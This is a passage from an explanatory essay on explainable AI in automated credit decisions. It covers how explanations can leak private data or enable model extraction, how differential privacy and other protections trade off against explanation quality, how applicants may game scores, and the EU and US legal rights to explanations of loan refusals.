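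*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier review, links better explanations to greater leakage. Oksuz and colleagues reject this as a general rule, because an explanation helps an attacker only if it preserves the information the attack needs. For example, the bank could list the reasons for its decision in order, without the numbers. The applicant would still learn that her postcode counted against her, but a stranger could no longer calculate her income. Some attacks also succeed partly because they use better techniques. In one study of image classifiers, even a version of the attack that used no explanations did much better than older attacks.

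### Protection and its price

*Differential privacy* guarantees that adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result of a computation. Developers usually achieve it by limiting each record's influence on the model during training and adding random noise.

An explanation that depends only on such a model keeps the guarantee, but only for the people in the training data. The guarantee does not protect past applicants whose records SHAP uses for comparison, or an applicant whose letter someone intercepts. It also does not stop a rival from copying the model.

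Privacy protection can greatly reduce the quality of explanations. Besides the loss of faithfulness that Cresswell cites, Oksuz and colleagues report another study in which practical privacy settings made membership inference harder but could substantially damage both the classifier and its explanations. Private training can also move the boundary between acceptance and refusal, which may make counterfactual advice harder to follow. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) compares adding the protection to the model, to the counterfactual generator, or to both. Extraction was barely more effective with private counterfactuals than with none, and the private counterfactuals were still somewhat useful.

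Protection aimed at one attack can reduce the usefulness of explanations much less. *DeepLeak* (2026) tests clipping, masking and noise on 15 explanation methods. These measures reduced membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. These results hold for the attacks tested, whereas differential privacy also limits attacks not yet invented. The wrong kind of noise gives very little protection. In one test against model extraction, altering the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

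The bank could also round each target ratio down to a multiple of five. Its letter to the northern applicant would then give a target of 35% instead of 36%. She would still get the loan, but she would have to lower her ratio by one percentage point more than necessary. Random noise would be worse for her, because a letter with a target of 38% would lead to a second refusal. Rounding would only slow down a rival, which could still find the border by raising the income on its invented applications until the target changed from 35% to 40%.

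### Applicants who game the score

Applicants can use an explanation to *game* the model, which means raising their scores without becoming more likely to repay. An applicant told to lower her debt ratio may pay off a debt, which leaves her more money for repayments, or she may game the model by hiding the debt.

Suppose the bank lends to 100 people with a reported ratio of 36%, and 95 of them repay. Another 20 people then hide debts to report the same ratio, and only 14 repay. The share who repay falls from 95% to 91%, and the bank may tighten its limit for everyone.

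Secrecy would prevent some of this, but it would also deny honest applicants useful advice. Checking debts against credit records is a better defence where such records exist. Secrecy is hardest to justify for features that people can't easily fake or change, such as a verified address, but the postcode penalty is probably the rule the bank would most like to hide.

*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) describes a compromise in an EU regulation on online platforms. Search engines must publish the main parameters that determine their rankings, but they need not publish details of their algorithms that would let someone harm consumers by manipulating the results.

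### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Where the regulation allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

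In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but an Austrian court found in 2019 that it had broken the GDPR. The company still gave her no further information, and the city authority in Vienna refused to enforce the judgment. The information she already had was misleading, since it included a score that suggested very good credit.

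The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so the company could not just send her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

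The words "actually applied" in effect require faithfulness, and "concise" requires simplicity. A counterfactual about the ratio would probably not be enough for the northern applicant, because she must be able to understand which of her data the bank used and how. Her letter would have to mention her postcode. The ruling doesn't specify how much error an explanation may contain, although Rao would want it to.

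A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to explanations of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 86*, text as of 27 July 2026). The right applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's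 creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a refusal that a loan officer signs after reading an AI system's score. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. For this reason, its practical effect will probably be limited, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc.

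It is not entirely clear when the right under Article 86 begins to apply. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The month before, amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The postponed rules are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, and a bank might argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

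### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the minimum score is not enough. But according to the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

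A letter that listed "debt-to-income ratio, area of residence, income" might therefore be specific enough. (Whether the bank may use the applicant's area at all is a separate question.) The letter would reveal less to a rival than the explanation European law requires, but the applicant would not learn what ratio would have got her the loan.

The commentary also lets lenders choose whether to compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. Compared with the bank's typical applicant, the northern applicant has three reasons for refusal, including her income of £32,000. Suppose that people who only just pass typically earn £30,000, have a ratio of 35% and live in the south. She earns more than they do, so her income would not be a reason under this comparison, and the bank could truthfully send her either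 list of reasons.

### Where legal and technical demands meet

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues compare five technical desired properties of explanations with five they draw from European law. The technical ones are simplicity, faithfulness, input stability, equal faithfulness across groups, and accuracy, by which they mean how well the explanation itself predicts the true outcomes.

| Legal desideratum | What it requires | Technical counterpart |
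|---|---|---|
| Normativity | The content matches what the relevant laws demand | None, but it guides the choice of method |
| Purposefulness | The explanation serves the law's aim, such as letting someone contest a decision | None, but it guides the choice of method |
| Truthfulness | The information is accurate, truthful and complete | The other four technical desiderata |
| Intelligibility | The language and presentation are clear | Simplicity |
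| Accessibility | People can easily find or obtain the explanation | None |

One recommended approach is to start with the law to decide what an explanation must contain, then balance the technical properties against truthfulness and intelligibility. The last step is to check the result against the law again and start over if it falls short.

Truthfulness matches less closely than they suggest. If the model rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, a faithful explanation reproduces the mistake and is therefore inaccurate by their definition. Input stability can also conflict with truthfulness, because the true advice for two almost identical applicants is sometimes opposite.

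The largest difference is between explaining a decision and justifying it. "A northern postcode removed ten points" explains part of the refusal. To justify it, the bank must show that it obtained the data lawfully and was entitled to use them in this way. No measurement of an explainer can establish that. Zhang and colleagues' audit graph therefore lacks a step between understandable explanations and legal compliance.

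Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also argue that the AI Act's duty to ensure AI literacy contributes to an almost general obligation to make systems explainable. The 2026 amendments have weakened that argument. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that organisations now only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

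### Who needs to see what

Accountability requires someone who can examine the model and has the power to act on what she finds, but the bank need not publish everything. An applicant needs to know which of her data affected the decision, how they affected it and what would have changed it. An inspector needs to run the model herself. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand the information they need and must keep it confidential. The public could receive the main criteria and the acceptance rates for each part of the city. The Court's procedure for trade secrets already varies access in this way, since a judge may see a formula that the applicant may not.

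These explanations can differ in detail, but they must not contradict one another. The misleading score in the Austrian case shows why an inspector should compare a company's letters with its model rather than examine the model alone. The arrangement also depends on competent inspectors, and in mid-2026 several EU countries had still not appointed authorities to supervise certain systems under the AI Act.

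Applicants can also check the bank by comparing their letters. If the northern applicant and her southern neighbour compared theirs, they would see that the bank gave them different scores for the same income and ratio, and could suspect the postcode penalty without help from any authority. But a rival copies the model in much the same way, by collecting many explanations. If the bank makes its letters vague enough to stop the rival, it also makes unfair rules harder for applicants to discover.

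Public bodies have a weaker claim to secrecy than companies, because they rarely have competitors and people cannot choose another provider. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against a system that the Dutch government used to detect benefit and tax fraud. The state had not given people enough information to understand its decisions or check that it had followed the law.
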